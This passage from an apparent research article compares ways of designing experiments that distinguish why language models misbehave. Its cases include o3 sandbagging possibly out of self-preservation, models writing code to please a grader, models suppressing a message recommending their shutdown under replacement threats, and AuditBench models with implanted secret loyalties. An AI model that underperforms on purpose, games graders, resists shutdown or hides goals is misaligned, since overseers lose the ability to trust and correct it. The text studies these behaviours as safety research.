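A small gap is harder to interpret than a large one, because the model may not care about the grader or may fail to recall the new belief during the task. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably. The method also takes a lot of compute. They fine-tuned 36 models for each of four o3 checkpoints, to cover every pair of four authorities with each of three coding-style features in both directions. They did not use a design criterion to decide which of these to run first.

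### Rescoring two of the tests

The sandbagging and grader tests can show what a formal criterion would add. The probabilities below are illustrative assumptions, loosely based on the reported rates. Each case has three explanations with equal priors.

The first explanation for sandbagging is confusion, and the second is firm self-preservation, which doesn't depend on how the instructions are worded. The third, suggested by the objection about o3, is that the model wants to protect itself but underperforms only when unclear instructions give it an excuse. The last test in the table, which is new, keeps the confusing instructions but makes the consequence harmless, so a high score only keeps the model out of a published ranking.

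| Probability of underperforming | Confusion | Firm self-preservation | Self-preservation with an excuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Clear instructions | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Harmless consequence | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

For the grader test, we assume that the model usually writes comprehensions and that salience has no net effect when the documents describe both styles equally.

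| Probability of writing a comprehension | Pleases the grader | Pleases the users | Salience only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader wants comprehensions, users not mentioned | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Grader wants comprehensions, users want loops | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Grader wants loops, users want comprehensions | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The next table scores plans of two independent runs. The worst-pair score is the smallest Bhattacharyya distance between any two explanations.

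| Plan | EIG (nats) | Worst pair |
|---|---|---|
| Original sandbagging test twice | 0 | 0 |
| Clear instructions twice | 0.327 | 0 |
| Clear instructions once, harmless consequence once | 0.374 | 0.255 |
| Single belief twice | 0 | 0 |
| Opposing beliefs, same copy twice | 0.470 | 0 |
| Opposing beliefs, each copy once | 0.614 | 0.511 |

Both criteria choose the same plan in each case and reject the tests that the researchers found uninformative, but they score the plans in between differently. In the sandbagging case, the test with clear instructions gets 87% of the best EIG score, because it separates firm self-preservation from the other two explanations. Its worst-pair score is zero, because no number of runs with clear instructions could distinguish confusion from self-preservation with an excuse.

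The argument about o3 is therefore partly about which explanations to consider. If the third explanation is left out, clear instructions are an excellent test, and if the model is confused, about seven runs would typically be enough to establish that with 99% certainty. If the third explanation is included, the experimenter also has to vary the consequences, as in the earlier o3 tests.

The second copy in the grader test has a similar role, because with only the first copy, a model that pleases the grader behaves exactly like one that writes comprehensions out of habit. The worst-pair criterion would require the second copy from the start. Maximizing EIG would also select it for the second run, but if the experimenter could do only one run, the EIG score would not show that two explanations were still indistinguishable.

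### Effects across 23 models

An experimenter can vary many features of the situation at random and estimate the effect of each, instead of choosing tests to separate particular motives. The UK AI Security Institute published a large study of this kind, *Propensity Inference*, in April 2026. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) collected 628,653 samples from 23 language models in 11 environments. In each environment, the model could do something people would disapprove of, such as suppressing a message that recommended shutting the model down.

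The researchers varied 12 factors independently. Six were strategic, meaning they should matter to an agent pursuing its own ends. Examples are a threat of replacement and a conflict between the agent's goal and the humans' goals. The others included the date and the amount of irrelevant text. The researchers used a logistic regression to estimate how much each factor changed the odds of bad behavior.

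To compare the two groups, the researchers averaged how much the strategic factors explained alone and how much they added to the other factors, then divided by what all 12 explained together. This strategic share was slightly over half, and between 30% and 70% for most models. It showed no clear trend with capability. Some evidence suggested that more capable models respond more strongly to goal conflict, but the models varied a lot.

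Goal conflict had an especially large effect on recent Claude models in an environment where the user asks the assistant to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips. The models often asked the user for clarification instead of sending the email. An effect like this doesn't identify a motive, because a model with its own agenda might ask in order to delay, and a conscientious assistant might also ask before acting in a dispute.

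One factor, whether the model's action would work, came closer to separating the explanations. A model that misbehaves to bring about an outcome should misbehave more often when its action would work, but this factor made little difference. Järviniemi and colleagues treat the result as some evidence against strongly consequence-driven behavior. They caution that the models may have missed the cues about whether an action would work, because these were subtler than the descriptions of threats and conflicts.

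The study also shows how a search for bad behavior can distort later tests. Researchers often revise an environment until a model misbehaves in it. If they then remove the threat to the model, misbehavior will probably fall even if the threat did not cause it, because almost any change makes the environment less finely tuned to produce misbehavior. To limit this problem, Järviniemi and colleagues tried out their revisions on randomly chosen models and combinations of factors. Researchers running the sandbagging test could take a similar precaution by making irrelevant changes about as large as the one being tested and measuring how far the sandbagging rate falls.

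The researchers did use one formal design rule, which varied the number of samples across model–environment pairs to reduce the expected uncertainty of their estimates. That rule is for measuring effects, not for choosing between motives. The researchers write that they did not manage to state explicit models of how the AIs make decisions or to test such models against each other. Without explicit decision models, there are no predicted action distributions to compare using EIG or a worst-pair criterion.

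### Models with known goals

None of these studies compared design criteria on language models whose goals were known. The goals were known in the cooking experiment, but it changed several parts of the method at once. The other studies chose their tests by judgment or at random, or ran every combination.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models with implanted behaviors, such as secret political loyalties, that the models don't disclose when asked. They use these models to evaluate auditing techniques, but the models could also be used to compare ways of choosing tests. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* proposes a harder trial with two models that take the same bad action, one deliberately and the other by mistake. In a rough attempt at this, one model had instructions to send money to an address one letter away from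 the right one. The other paid the right person, and the researchers then edited its record to show the wrong address throughout.

The three models that Højmark and colleagues trained to please different authorities may be the simplest place to start, because the list of goals is short and the right answer is known. Researchers would use each criterion to choose from the same pairs of opposing beliefs, with the same predictions and budget, and count how often it led to the right authority. The predictions would have to come from separately trained models, since measuring them on the models under test would reveal the answer.
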